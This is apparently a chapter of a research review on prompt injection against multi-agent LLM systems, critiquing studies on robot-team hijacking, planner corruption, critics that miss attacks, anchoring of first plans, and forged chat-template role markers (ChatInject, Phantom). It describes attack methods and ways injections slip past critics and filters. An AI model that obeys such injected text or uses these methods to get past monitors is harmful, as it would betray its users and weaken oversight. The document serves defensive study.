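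The attack rates in this comparison also come from requests made directly by the user, not from injected text. A real user could have good reason to make some of these requests, such as changing the password on their own account. A system that uses its tools well will complete more of them, but this does not show that it would follow instructions injected by someone else.

Other studies disagree with one another. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models that produced better travel plans, articles and code were also more likely to take harmful actions. But in the public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, models with higher scores on a science exam were slightly less vulnerable. The correlation was −0.31 across only 13 models, so the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to weakly positive. Dziemian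 and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

*INFUSE* has mixed evidence on whether better models are more vulnerable. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-5-nano, as the theory predicts, but the newer GPT-5.4 had an attack rate of 12.6%, less than half of GPT-5's. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the highest rate, 42%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a better model will be either safer or more dangerous.

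### Several robots and one prompt

PEAR's planner and executor exchange messages. In some systems the roles are even more closely linked, because they read the same text. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) attacked one such system, LLaMAR, in a simulated kitchen. Its planner divides up the work, its actor (the executor) chooses each robot's next move, and its verifier (the critic) judges whether a sub-task is complete. All three use a shared prompt containing the user's task, the robots' observations, their memory and the list of sub-tasks. By default, a single call to the actor produces the next move for every robot.

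Nagaraja and colleagues used direct injection, which added text to the user's task, and indirect injection, which added text to a robot's observations as though the robot had read a notice on the wall. LLaMAR cannot read signs, so they put the text directly into the list of observations. The attacker wanted the robots either to break a mug and an egg or to carry out a four-step sequence that ended with a knife shut in the microwave.

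Each attack's score was the fraction of the attacker's steps that the robots completed, so a score of 0.50 can mean that the robots broke one of two objects in every run. A separate program checked the simulator's records, which kept injected text from affecting the scores. The study has 252 runs, all on GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, with only five runs in most conditions.

In 55% of 80 runs, a single robot achieved at least part of the attacker's goal and failed the user's task. In another 12.5%, it achieved at least part of the attacker's goal and also completed the user's task, so a monitor that checked only for task completion would miss the attack. The robot resisted the attack and completed the user's task in 7.5% of runs.

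Injecting text into the task and into the observations worked about equally well for breaking objects, but the task worked better for the longer knife sequence. Across three of the framings tested, the average score for that sequence was 0.45 with the text in the task and 0.15 with it in the observations. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner, which reads the task and can turn a long attack into ordered sub-tasks. They say that text in the observations reaches only the actor. But in their later runs, the planner also picked up text from a robot's observations and wrote harmful sub-tasks based on it. The difference may instead arise because both modules are more likely to follow text in the user's task than text in an observation.

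#### From one robot to another

Text planted in one robot's observations sometimes affected other robots. With two robots, called Alice and Bob, text planted in Alice's observations led Bob to take harmful actions in all five runs, although Bob's observations were clean. Text planted in Bob's observations never affected Alice. With three robots, text planted in the first robot's observations affected each of the other two in three of five runs, and text planted in the last robot's observations affected neither.

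The paper attributes the direction of the effect to the order of the prompt, claiming that the model has already chosen Alice's move by the time it reaches the text in Bob's observations. That can't be right as stated, because a language model processes the entire prompt before writing the first move. The paper's counts of harmful actions suggest instead that the model tends to give extra jobs to robots later in the list. When both robots received the text through their observations, Bob averaged 7.2 harmful actions and Alice 2.4. When only Alice received it, Bob still did more of the damage, while Alice mostly kept putting food in the fridge. A monitor looking for the misbehaving robot would therefore have flagged Bob, even though the text came in through Alice. Nobody swapped the order of the robots or targeted the middle one, and either test would help settle the question.

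#### Separate calls

Nagaraja and colleagues then gave each robot its own call to the actor, containing only that robot's observations. Bob took no harmful actions in five runs. When they repeated the shared-call condition, the text spread to Bob in three runs out of five, down from all five the first time. In total, the text spread to Bob in eight of the ten shared-call runs and none of the five separate-call runs, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Separate calls did not protect Alice, who still followed the text in her own observations.

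The best evidence that a planner's errors do not always spread comes from the five runs with separate calls, in which the robots still shared a planner. In three of those runs, the planner put harmful sub-tasks on the list that Bob received, and Bob ignored them. Seven further versions of the text targeted the planner, and four replaced its plan entirely. Bob ignored those plans too, although each version was run only once.

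Bob's prompt still contained the user's original task, and Bob followed that task when the plan contradicted it. PEAR's executor instead works from the planner's steps and is instructed to follow them exactly. An executor may withstand a corrupted planner if it can compare the plan with what the user asked for, but that comparison fails when the attack comes through the user's task itself.

The planted text was more effective when it seemed to agree with the task. Four versions aimed at the robots' shared memory urged one of the robots, Bob, to drop his work or do something else, and he took no harmful action. Another version presented the harmful act as a way to protect the food he was moving. It entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's written reasoning in four. In one run he acted on it, after finishing the user's task. In the others he did the right work but often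 gave the planted text as his reason.

### Shared memory and shared files

Shared memory makes this kind of spread easy in ordinary software too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that AutoGen's group chat gives every agent the same history, so one poisoned message reaches them all. Developers can also make agents share memory by accident if they connect them to the same store and give each agent's section the same name.

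Keeping memories separate may have little effect on ordinary work, since GPT systems in PEAR's tests did about as well with separate memories as with a shared one. But separation does not block every route between agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents with harmful goals left those goals for later agents to pursue, and some used shared files when the researchers switched off the memory tool. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants that belong to different people and have entirely private memories. The attack still spreads when one person's assistant writes a document that another person's assistant reads.

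## Corrupting the plan before work begins

A planner often reads more than the user's request before it writes its first plan. The software may add search results, company documents or tool output, and an outsider may have written some of that text. In July 2026, Wang tested how such text can affect a plan. The test system, PlanFlip, had a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same backbone model. The attacker could add text to the planner's input but could not change the user's goal or inspect the model's internals.

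Wang concludes that more capable models are easier to attack and that a critic cannot detect attacks on a planner that uses the same backbone model. Wang also concludes that DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length before answering, resists these attacks completely. The paper's tables undercut the claims about capability and DeepSeek-R1 and support only part of the claim about critics.

### Four disguises

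Each attack looks like something that a planner would expect to find in its input:

- Goal substitution looks like a retrieved document reporting that the user has clarified what they want. It gives the planner a different goal.
- Priority inversion looks like the result of a compliance check. It requires the planner to put an extra step first.
- Context pollution looks like passages from the organisation's knowledge base. It gives the planner false facts.
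- Role confusion looks like a settings update from an orchestrator. It gives the planner a new role with new limits.

None of the injected prompts contains an instruction to ignore the model's existing instructions, so a filter that searched for such phrases caught nothing. The executor only simulated tool use, so the results cover plans and verdicts, not damage.

### How the study scores a plan

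Wang measures the change in a plan by edit distance, the smallest number of steps that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one plan into the other:

plan change = edit distance ÷ number of steps in the longer plan

Suppose a user asks for a sales report, and the planner normally writes five steps: collect the figures, check them against the ledger, calculate totals, draft the report and send it to the manager. Under attack, the planner adds a step at the front that sends the figures to an outside address. The edit distance is 1 and the longer plan has six steps, so the plan change is 1/6, or 0.17. Replacing only the manager's address in the last step would give 1/5, or 0.20, and replacing all five steps would give 1.

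The paper also defines a "cascade amplification factor", the share of positions at which the two plans have different steps, and treats it as the same quantity, but in this example the values differ. The added step pushes all the other steps back by one place, so all five positions differ and the factor is 1 instead of 0.17. Neither number measures how harmful the change is. A planner that harmlessly reorganised half its steps would score higher than one that leaked the sales figures.

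The other two measures depend on the critic's label for each run:

attack success rate = share of attacked runs labelled drifted or unsafe

stealth = share of attacked runs labelled aligned

Every run gets one of the three labels, so the measures of success and stealth always add up to 1. The attack counts as a success if the critic notices the extra step in the sales plan, and as a failure if the critic approves the plan and the figures go out. Wang gives the attacker the opposite aim, which is to change the plan as much as possible while the critic still labels it aligned. One chart in the paper marks the region with high success and high stealth as the most dangerous, but no result can fall there.

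The scoring also undermines a test in which Wang removed the critic. Wang reports that the success rate then rose to 100% and concludes that critics filter out many attacks. But without a critic there is no verdict, so Wang must have counted every attack as a success. With the critic, GPT-4o's rate was 4%, which under the study's definition means that the critic approved 96% of the attacked plans and so filtered out almost none of them.

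### Is GPT-5 the most vulnerable?

The main experiment had 3,479 runs on nine models, all released in 2024 or 2025. The tasks were writing a financial report, finding medical information, helping with code and planning a trip. Wang ran each task without an attack and with each of the four disguises, for about 56 runs per combination of model and disguise.

GPT-5 had the highest success rate, 0.68, which Wang attributes to its skill at following instructions. But a high rate could also come from a critic that detects more or objects more readily. The table below averages the paper's detailed results, giving each task and disguise equal weight, so some rates differ slightly from the paper's averages.

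| Model | Plans flagged, attack | Plans flagged, no attack | Plan change, attack | Plan change, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69% | 18% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Plus | 52% | 0% | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42% | 2% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Grok-3 | 41% | 7% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| o1 | 37% | 0% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
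| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-5's critic flagged 18% of unattacked plans overall and 52% of unattacked travel plans. The attacks raised its flag rate by 51 percentage points, about the same as the 52 points for Qwen-Plus. Subtracting the baseline rate may slightly understate how well GPT-5 detects attacks, since a critic cannot flag the same plan twice, but it removes most of the gap between the two models.

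The plan-change figures do not depend on the critic, and GPT-5 does not stand out in them. Its plans vary a good deal from run to run even without an attack, and the attacks increased the change by only about 0.2. Only o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had smaller increases. Llama-3.3-70B had an increase of more than 0.5, even though its reported success rate was zero.

Critics differ in skill. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of finding errors in advanced mathematics, GPT-5 was better at spotting its own mistakes than Gemini 2.5 Pro was, and Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors of stronger models. These results fit the idea that GPT-5's critic caught more, but they don't establish it for planning. The critic also flagged ordinary travel plans, so at least part of its high rate came from objecting too readily.

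Measuring how much a plan changes can also miss an attack. Under priority inversion, the critic flagged every plan for o1's financial reports, yet the plans had changed by 0.47, less than the 0.54 recorded without an attack. A single added step can change what a plan does with little effect on its length or order.

### Vague tasks and specific tasks

Wang also concludes that specific tasks are harder to corrupt than vague ones, because a fixed destination, date and budget make an odd step stand out. The paper's text gives attack success rates on Qwen-Plus of 0.81 for the financial report, 0.69 for medical information, 0.62 for code and 0.44 for travel. The detailed results for the same model average about 0.70, 0.41, 0.48 and 0.49, in the same order. The financial report is the most vulnerable task in both sets of figures, but the least vulnerable is travel in the text and medical information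 in the detailed results.

Results from other models are inconclusive. The critics for DeepSeek-V3.1, Grok-3 and o1 rarely flagged attacked travel plans, as the theory predicts. But GPT-5's critic flagged 96% of them, a higher rate than for any other task. Llama-4-Maverick's critic flagged 80% of the coding plans and only 4% of the financial ones. Four tasks are too few to separate the effect of vagueness from that of other differences between finance and travel.

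In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) edited the stored plan of Agent-E, a web agent with a planner and an executor. The edit succeeded in 94.7% of runs when it pushed the agent towards an opinion, such as which product had been most influential, and in 18.7% when it pushed the agent towards a false fact. Each figure covers 75 runs with GPT-4o as the planner. The task and the attacker's goal both changed between the two sets of runs, though, and it may be easier to get a model to express a strange opinion than to deny something it can look up.

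These edits worked much better when they seemed to continue the user's task. Attempts to extract private data never succeeded with an unrelated instruction, but succeeded in 53.3% of runs when a chain of plausible steps led from the user's request to the leak. Standard warnings in the system prompt combined with markers around outside text greatly reduced ordinary injections through web pages. They did less against edits to the plan, which still succeeded 46% of the time on a second set of tasks. The markers label retrieved content as data, and a line in the agent's own plan does not look like retrieved content. But the attacker needs write access to the agent's stored plan, which is far more access than a web page provides.

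### What the critics missed

The GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B critics approved nearly every attacked plan, even though the plans had changed far more than usual. Wang calls this a correlated-agent blind spot and attributes it to the planner and critic sharing the same underlying model, so that text that misleads the planner also misleads the critic.

To check that the changes mattered, Wang had two other models score, from 0 to 1, how well the plans matched the user's goal. Ordinary plans scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had approved averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. An average of 0.80 could mean that most plans were slightly off or that a fifth of them had abandoned the goal entirely, and Wang does not say which.

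Wang describes both judges as independent of the systems under test, but one of them was Llama-3.3-70B, which had written some of the plans and approved them as critic. The averages above come from the other judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, so they don't depend on Llama's scores. As critic, Llama approved every attacked plan, but as judge it gave such plans lower scores and agreed closely with DeepSeek. If the backbone model alone caused the critic to miss the changes, Llama should have missed them as judge too.

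The comparison of defences has a similar contradiction. Wang asked each model to critique its own plan. According to the text, this caught nothing on Llama, but the paper's table shows that it flagged 100% of plans under goal substitution, 85% under priority inversion, 40% under context pollution and 30% under role confusion. On GPT-4o, self-critique never flagged more than 10%. When GPT-4o instead rated each step of a plan against the goal, it flagged 59% under goal substitution and 75% under priority inversion. The task set in the prompt seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

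The explanation also has a gap. By the paper's definition, the critic does not read the planted text, so the attack can reach it only through wording that the planner and executor carry forward. A lenient prompt, or executor outputs that made a bad plan look reasonable, could produce the same approvals. Nobody tested the explanation directly by swapping in a critic from another model family while keeping everything else the same.

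### The two proposed defences

GoalAnchorCheck, one of two defences in the paper, has the system's own backbone model score every step from 0 to 1 and flags the plan if the average is below 0.4. Averaging makes it easy to miss a single bad step. If the five ordinary steps in the sales example each scored 0.9 and the leak scored 0, the average would be 0.75 and the plan would pass.

CrossAgentConsensus has a model from a different family plan the same task without seeing the planted text. It flags the original plan if the plan change between the two plans is more than 0.4. It flagged between 43% and 89% of attacked plans on GPT-4o, depending on the disguise, and between 80% and 100% on Llama-3.3-70B. With both defences running, at least one flagged 90% or more of attacked plans in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and disguise.

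These rates mean little without a false positive rate, the share of ordinary plans that a defence flags, because a defence that flagged every plan would score 100%. The paper does not give a false positive rate for either defence. CrossAgentConsensus can flag good plans, because two good plans for the same task can have few steps in common. Even with no attack and no second model, o1's plan change averaged 0.40, at the threshold, and GPT-5's was 0.45 on the coding task.

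#### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest warning. Its plans reportedly changed by exactly 0.00 under all four disguises. Wang suggests that R1's written reasoning may explain this by making it compare each piece of context with the goal before planning. But CrossAgentConsensus flagged every one of those plans. The main text mentions this only for context pollution and role confusion, while the appendix gives a 100% flag rate for all four.

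The two results cannot both be favourable. If the attacked plans were identical to R1's ordinary ones, a defence that flagged every attacked plan would also flag practically every ordinary one, for a false positive rate near 100% on this model. If the defence was right to flag the attacked plans, they had changed and R1 was not resistant.

R1's plan change of 0.00 is odd because R1 also scored 0.00 without an attack, even though the planner's settings allowed some randomness and every other model's plans varied on at least two of the four tasks. A fault in the software that read R1's plans would explain this, for example if the software replaced each one with the same empty or default plan. There is no direct evidence of such a fault, but until someone inspects the plans, R1's score is not evidence of resistance.

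The results without a critic are also inconsistent. The paper first reports that the attack success rate reached 100% on all nine models, but shortly afterward it reports that R1's rose only to 15% under goal substitution and role confusion. It gives detailed results of this test only for Qwen-Plus and GPT-4o, so a reader cannot tell which figure for R1 is correct.

### A critic on a different model

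Wang calls different backbone models "a security prerequisite". CrossAgentConsensus does not show this, because its second planner not only comes from another model family but also never reads the planted text. A copy of the first model that didn't read the planted text might do just as well. Defences that check each action against a trusted plan also rely on isolating a planner from outside text, which does not require a second model family.

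Research on ordinary mistakes provides better evidence for using a different model as the critic. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check answers to mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions. They measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. If 60% of all answers and 75% of accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 points. Checkers from another model family produced the largest gains, and models checking their own answers produced the smallest. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a closely related model.

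Changing the supplier has limited benefit, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. On one large set of questions, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. After allowing for accuracy and other features, having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 points on that set and 7 points on another. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across developers. Wang cites this paper in support of using different models, but it also suggests that two strong models from rival companies may miss the same thing.

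Neither study had an attacker, so their figures can't be used to predict how often a critic would catch an injection. Using a critic from another model family is still a sensible precaution, and it costs little if a company already pays for two models. The critic should also receive the user's original goal and a question about each step, because GPT-4o and Llama improved so much when the question changed.

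PlanFlip provides evidence that planted text changes plans on most of the models tested, and that two critics approved plans that an outside judge rated worse. It never attacked the executor, so it provides no evidence on whether the planner is a better target. Dong and colleagues compared the two and concluded that corrupting the planner does more damage.

*Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* gives firmer evidence that a corrupted plan does harm, because it scored completed work. A manipulated agent description cut task success even if the planner never called that agent. The description was in the planner's input from the moment someone registered the agent, so it affected every later request. As a defence, the researchers removed everything from descriptions except the agent's own function, inputs, outputs and conditions of use, which brought performance back close to normal.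 Without this filter, sentences telling the planner how to plan would not stand out, because at least 23% of the 32,000 descriptions the researchers sampled from public marketplaces contained material outside those categories.

### When later evidence does not correct the first plan

PlanFlip's planner writes its plan once. Many agents instead revise the plan after each tool result, which should give them several chances to recover from a bad start. Zang, Wang and colleagues found in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (September 2026) that most of the recovery happens in the first round of feedback. If the agent still favors what the attacker wants after that round, it usually continues to do so.

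The attacker in the study supplies one document that the agent has to assess, such as a product description or a loan application. The agent's tools remain trustworthy and return facts that contradict the attacker's preferred answer. In one example, a bank's agent must decide whether to directly approve a loan for a freelancer whose debts take up 55% of income. The bank's policy tool reports that anyone above 50% needs a manual review. An agent that used its tools properly would reach the right decision however persuasive the application was. The study had 112 such tasks in 16 fields.

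The document can favour one outcome just by how it presents the facts, without containing an instruction. This is a borderline case of prompt injection, closer to the slanted sales material people deal with every day.

#### The first round of feedback

Zang and colleagues first used three existing attacks against four agent designs running on GPT-5.1. All four designs revised their plans after tool results, and some also had the model criticise its own work or look things up in a separate source. The first round of feedback corrected 46% of the slanted plans, the second corrected 13% of those still slanted, and the third corrected 7% of the rest. At those rates, about 44 of every 100 slanted plans would survive all three rounds.

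The correction rates might have fallen only because the easy cases were corrected first. To test this, the researchers forced the slanted direction to stay in the plan during one chosen round and let the others run normally. Blocking correction in the first round raised the final attack success rate by 29.9 percentage points. That round normally corrected about 46 plans in every 100, so the later rounds corrected only about a third of those. The later rounds were therefore worse at correcting even the easy cases, although the forced plan was by then part of the history the agent was reading. Blocking correction in the second round raised the rate by 9.0 points, and blocking it in the third raised it by 3.8.

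The same material also succeeded more often when the agent read it before planning (43.5%) than when it arrived after three rounds (29.9%), with the same number of rounds remaining in each case.

#### Why the slant persists

The attack succeeds partly because the agent keeps rereading its own earlier plans. Its success rate fell from 43.5% to 27.2% when Zang and colleagues replaced the parts of the history that supported the attacker's outcome with neutral text, and to 30.7% when they showed the agent only its latest round.

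Attacks succeeded more often when the initial plan was moderately slanted than when it was extremely slanted. The success rate was 45.1% when the plan leaned towards the attacker's outcome but kept the proper criteria. It fell to 37.4% when the plan openly ignored the opposing criteria, and the first round of feedback caught more of the errors. With a neutral initial plan, the rate was 17.3%. A critic that checks for obviously broken plans will therefore tend to miss the moderately slanted ones, which survive feedback better.

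The agents also failed to collect the evidence they needed. Attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time when the tool results contained no contrary facts, 43.5% when the agent searched for itself, and 18.3% when the researchers gave it all the relevant facts at once. More than half of the attacks that succeeded when the agent did its own searching apparently depended on it not finding the evidence. "Anchoring" only partly describes that failure. The word better fits the 18.3% of cases in which the agent had all the relevant facts and still decided wrongly.

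Other research has found that models hold on to their first answers to varying degrees. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models were less willing to change an answer they could still see, and copying the visible answer did not fully explain this. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information changes the correct answer. In its round-by-round experiments, which used GPT-5.1, the model kept its initial answer in 43% of such conversations on one kind of reasoning and 5% on another. The weakness evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

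Giving a model more time to think may not help. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) studied a simpler form of anchoring, in which a number in the prompt shifts the model's estimate towards it, and found that longer reasoning did not reduce the shift. Telling the model to restate every number before answering reduced it slightly on all five test items, but the effect was too small and the items too few to be sure of it.

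#### An attack built around the first plan

Zang and colleagues built an automated attack, InitAnchor, to exploit the weakness. A model wrote slanted documents for practice tasks, and the software scored each one on the first plan that resulted. Documents scored well if they moved the plan in the intended direction, left it looking normal and kept their influence when contrary evidence appeared. When a document scored poorly, a model revised the general writing rules behind it for the next attempt. The rules then stayed fixed for the real tasks, so the attack adapted during practice but revised nothing in response to a particular victim.

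In one version of the attack, the attacker could query the target system up to 50 times and see summaries of its plans. In the other, the attacker practised on a substitute model without access to the target. Across six agent designs and five backbone models, the success rate averaged 76.1% with access and 72.0% without it. With an unaltered document, the agents chose the attacker's preferred outcome only 9.0% of the time. A group of language models judged the outcomes and agreed with human annotators in 89% to 96% of cases, depending on the agent design. This is much stronger evidence than the critic's verdict, which PlanFlip used.

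Two of the six designs had extra security instructions. These warned the agent that outside material might contain misleading claims or biased framing and told it not to follow instructions found there. The table averages results over the five backbone models.

| Agent design | Attacker's access to the target | Ordinary prompt | Security prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Limited | 76% | 74% |
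| Self-Refine | None | 71% | 70% |
| Reflexion | Limited | 79% | 74% |
| Reflexion | None | 71% | 74% |

The largest improvement was about 5 points, and in one case the attack worked slightly better with the security prompt than without it. Individual results typically varied by about 6 points between repeated runs, so the prompts had little or no reliable effect. Telling an agent not to follow instructions cannot help much when the document contains no instructions. The warning about biased framing was more relevant, but it did not tell the agent which claims were biased or make it search for the missing facts.

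Rewriting the agent's history worked better. After each round, a second model kept the record of completed actions, tool calls and the evidence they returned, and removed recommendations, reasons and plans for later steps. On Reflexion, this reduced InitAnchor's success rate from 82% to 35% when the attacker had access to the target, and from 73% to 28% when it did not. Results were similar on ReAct, a simpler design without self-criticism. Zang and colleagues call these results preliminary and do not report how the rewriting affected ordinary work. An agent may need its earlier reasoning on a long task, and an attacker who knew about the rewriting could try to present the slant as evidence so that the second model would keep it.

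## Making injected text look like a trusted speaker

The slanted loan applications and product descriptions worked without giving the agent any instruction. If an attacker does give one, the agent may not follow it, because developers train models not to obey commands that arrive in a web page or a file. One way around this training is to make the command look as though the user or the developer wrote it.

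### How a model tells speakers apart

A chat model reads everything as one stream of text, so the software adds markers to show where each message begins and whether it comes from the system prompt, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. The layout of these markers is called a chat template, and each model family has its own. Many markers are special tokens, units of text reserved for this purpose. Some templates also mark the model's private reasoning and tool calls.

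The labels matter because developers train models to rank the speakers. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the system prompt first, followed by the user, the conversation history and finally tool output. In the paper's example, the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and a tool fetches an email. Depending on the conversation, the same email may be only information or may amount to a request for those details, in which case the model should obey the system prompt.

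Researchers have tried several ways of teaching the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses sample answers and pairs of better and worse answers to teach five levels, with tool output at the bottom. The model must follow the higher of two conflicting instructions, but it follows both if they are compatible. Taken literally, this could lead it to obey an injected request to send one more email, which may not conflict with anything the user or developer said. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on user prompts, half of which another model rewrote to conflict with the system prompt. It leaves out tool output, the channel that indirect injections use.

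Some models learn the ranking better than others. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models system prompts and user messages that disagreed about formatting, wording or style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the channel an instruction came through made no difference.

### Why imitation works

Even a well-trained ranking fails if the model misidentifies the speaker. Suppose a web page contains the marker that ends a tool's output, followed by the marker that opens the user's turn. If the software passes the page to the model unchanged, the model can mistake the text after those markers for a message from the user.

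The attacker may not need role markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could learn only how the markers affected the model. They then wrapped real users' messages in tool markers. In four open models, the probes still gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

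To test whether this confusion affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages in which they had planted a command to upload a private file. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which simply stated that the next text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% of the time when the probe rated it most like user text.

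This is good evidence about the effect of framing because the requested action never changed. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, since a framing that makes a command sound like the user's might also make it more persuasive in some other way. The link persisted among framings that all claimed to come from the user, which suggests that the probe measures more than that claim.

Ye and colleagues also planted text that imitated the model's private reasoning and justified the upload. Success rates rose to between 56% and 70%, from baselines of 2% or less on all but one model. Because the text added both a disguise and an argument, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

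*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), a follow-up on newer models, suggests that role confusion is only part of the explanation. It compares five internal signals on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two open models. Each signal's score is the chance that a random attack would look more suspicious than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their version of the role probe, which measured resemblance to system text, scored 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones on Qwen3.6, but 0.80 and 0.76 on Gemma 4. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's task separated successful attacks from failed ones better, scoring 0.95 and 0.69 on Qwen3.6 and 0.89 and 0.64 on Gemma 4. Because the attacks differed in content as well as framing, these scores show which signals accompany success but not what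 caused it.

### ChatInject

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested attacks that forge the markers themselves. They planted a command in a tool's output and wrapped it in the backbone model's own template, so that part of it seemed to come from the system prompt and the rest from the user. They ran the tests on three of AgentDojo's four settings and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of injections against agents with tools. Across six open models, the forged markers raised the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, they raised it from 15.13% to 45.90%.

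The wording was the same with and without the markers, so this comparison isolates their effect. It cannot show which forged speaker mattered more, because every marked version used both.

Chang and colleagues also tested persuasion. Attackers often persuade a chatbot over several turns, but static text on a web page can't respond to the model, so the researchers planted a complete fake conversation. For each attack, GPT-4.1 wrote seven turns in which a user explains why the action is necessary and the assistant agrees to carry it out. They tested each conversation both with forged markers and as plain text. The table shows success rates on AgentDojo for each model, followed by the averages on both benchmarks.

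| Model | Plain command | Marked command | Plain conversation | Marked conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 17.5% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-oss | 0.3% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama-4 | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 48.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 24.7% |
| AgentDojo average | 5.2% | 32.1% | 20.0% | 39.0% |
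| InjecAgent average | 15.1% | 45.9% | 7.7% | 52.3% |

On average, most of the gain came from the markers. On AgentDojo, they added 27 points to the command and 19 to the conversation; on InjecAgent, they added 31 and 45. Without markers, replacing the command with a conversation added 15 points on AgentDojo but took away 7 on InjecAgent. With markers, it added only 6 or 7 points on either benchmark. Chang and colleagues describe a strong synergy between markers and conversation, but the figures support this only on InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, the two together added less than the sum of their separate gains.

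Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. A plain conversation hijacked Qwen-3 in most cases, while GPT-oss resisted it but was vulnerable to the markers. On AgentDojo, the marked conversation succeeded less often than the marked command against Llama-4 and Kimi-K2. Llama-4 completed only 23% of ordinary tasks there without an attack, so its low attack success rates don't show that it resists injection. On InjecAgent, the marked command succeeded against it 79% of the time.

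The effect of persuasion is harder to isolate than the effect of the markers. The conversation differed from the command in length and in the reason it gave, and it also told the agent to finish the user's task. Even the plain version named the speaker of each turn in ordinary words, and Ye and colleagues found that such claims about who is speaking can make a command register as user text. Longer conversations did not succeed more often, so repetition alone does not seem to persuade the model.

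#### The wrong markers

Markers from another model's template look just as official, so they can test whether a model responds to its own markers or to anything that looks official. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 obeyed the command 57% of the time with its own markers and at most 0.3% of the time with any other model's. When Chang and colleagues replaced characters in the right markers with lookalikes from other alphabets, attack success on AgentDojo fell to roughly the level of the plain command. The model was evidently responding to the specific markers it had learned.

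Some templates are similar enough that an attack written for one model works on another. Injections using Qwen-3's markers succeeded against Kimi-K2 in 54% of InjecAgent cases, compared with 16% for the plain command. Closed models, whose templates are not public, were also vulnerable to markers from related open models. On AgentDojo, GPT-oss's markers raised success against GPT-4o from 6% to 40%, and Grok-2's markers raised success against Grok-3 from 8% to 37%. Gemma-3's markers raised success against Gemini-2.5-Pro from 1% to 20% on InjecAgent but had little effect on AgentDojo.

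#### Defences

Chang and colleagues tested five defences on Qwen-3 and Grok-3. Three changed only the prompt, by warning the model, putting delimiters around tool output or repeating the user's request. Even with these defences, injections with forged markers succeeded more often than plain-text injections did with no defence. The prompt changes were therefore not enough, though they may have had some effect.

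The other two defences were separate detectors that scanned tool output for injections. Both lowered the success rate of every version of the attack, but they also kept the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks, because a single alarm removed the entire tool output. The plain conversation got past them more often than the marked one, so the detectors were probably reacting more to the markers than to the request.

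An alternative is to strip out the markers, but the filter would need to catch near matches as well as exact ones, because slightly altered markers still outperformed plain text on all three models tested.

### Phantom

ChatInject copies a known template. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) presents Phantom, a system that automates the search for structures that work when the target's template is secret. Phantom starts from 78 published templates, generates variants, and uses the target model's replies to choose among them.

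Phantom averaged a 79.76% attack success rate on AgentDojo against a group of mostly closed models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. An unaltered template from an open model related to the target averaged 54.09%, compared with 39.86% for AgentDojo's most effective plain-text attack and 38.46% for a version of ChatInject. The unaltered template's result shows how much transfers from open models to closed ones without any search. Phantom's higher figure also reflects up to 100 rounds of tuning, which the other attacks lacked, so it measures the whole attack rather than the effect of the disguise alone. The exception was Gemini-2.5-Flash, which often failed to carry out the attacker's task in complex settings.

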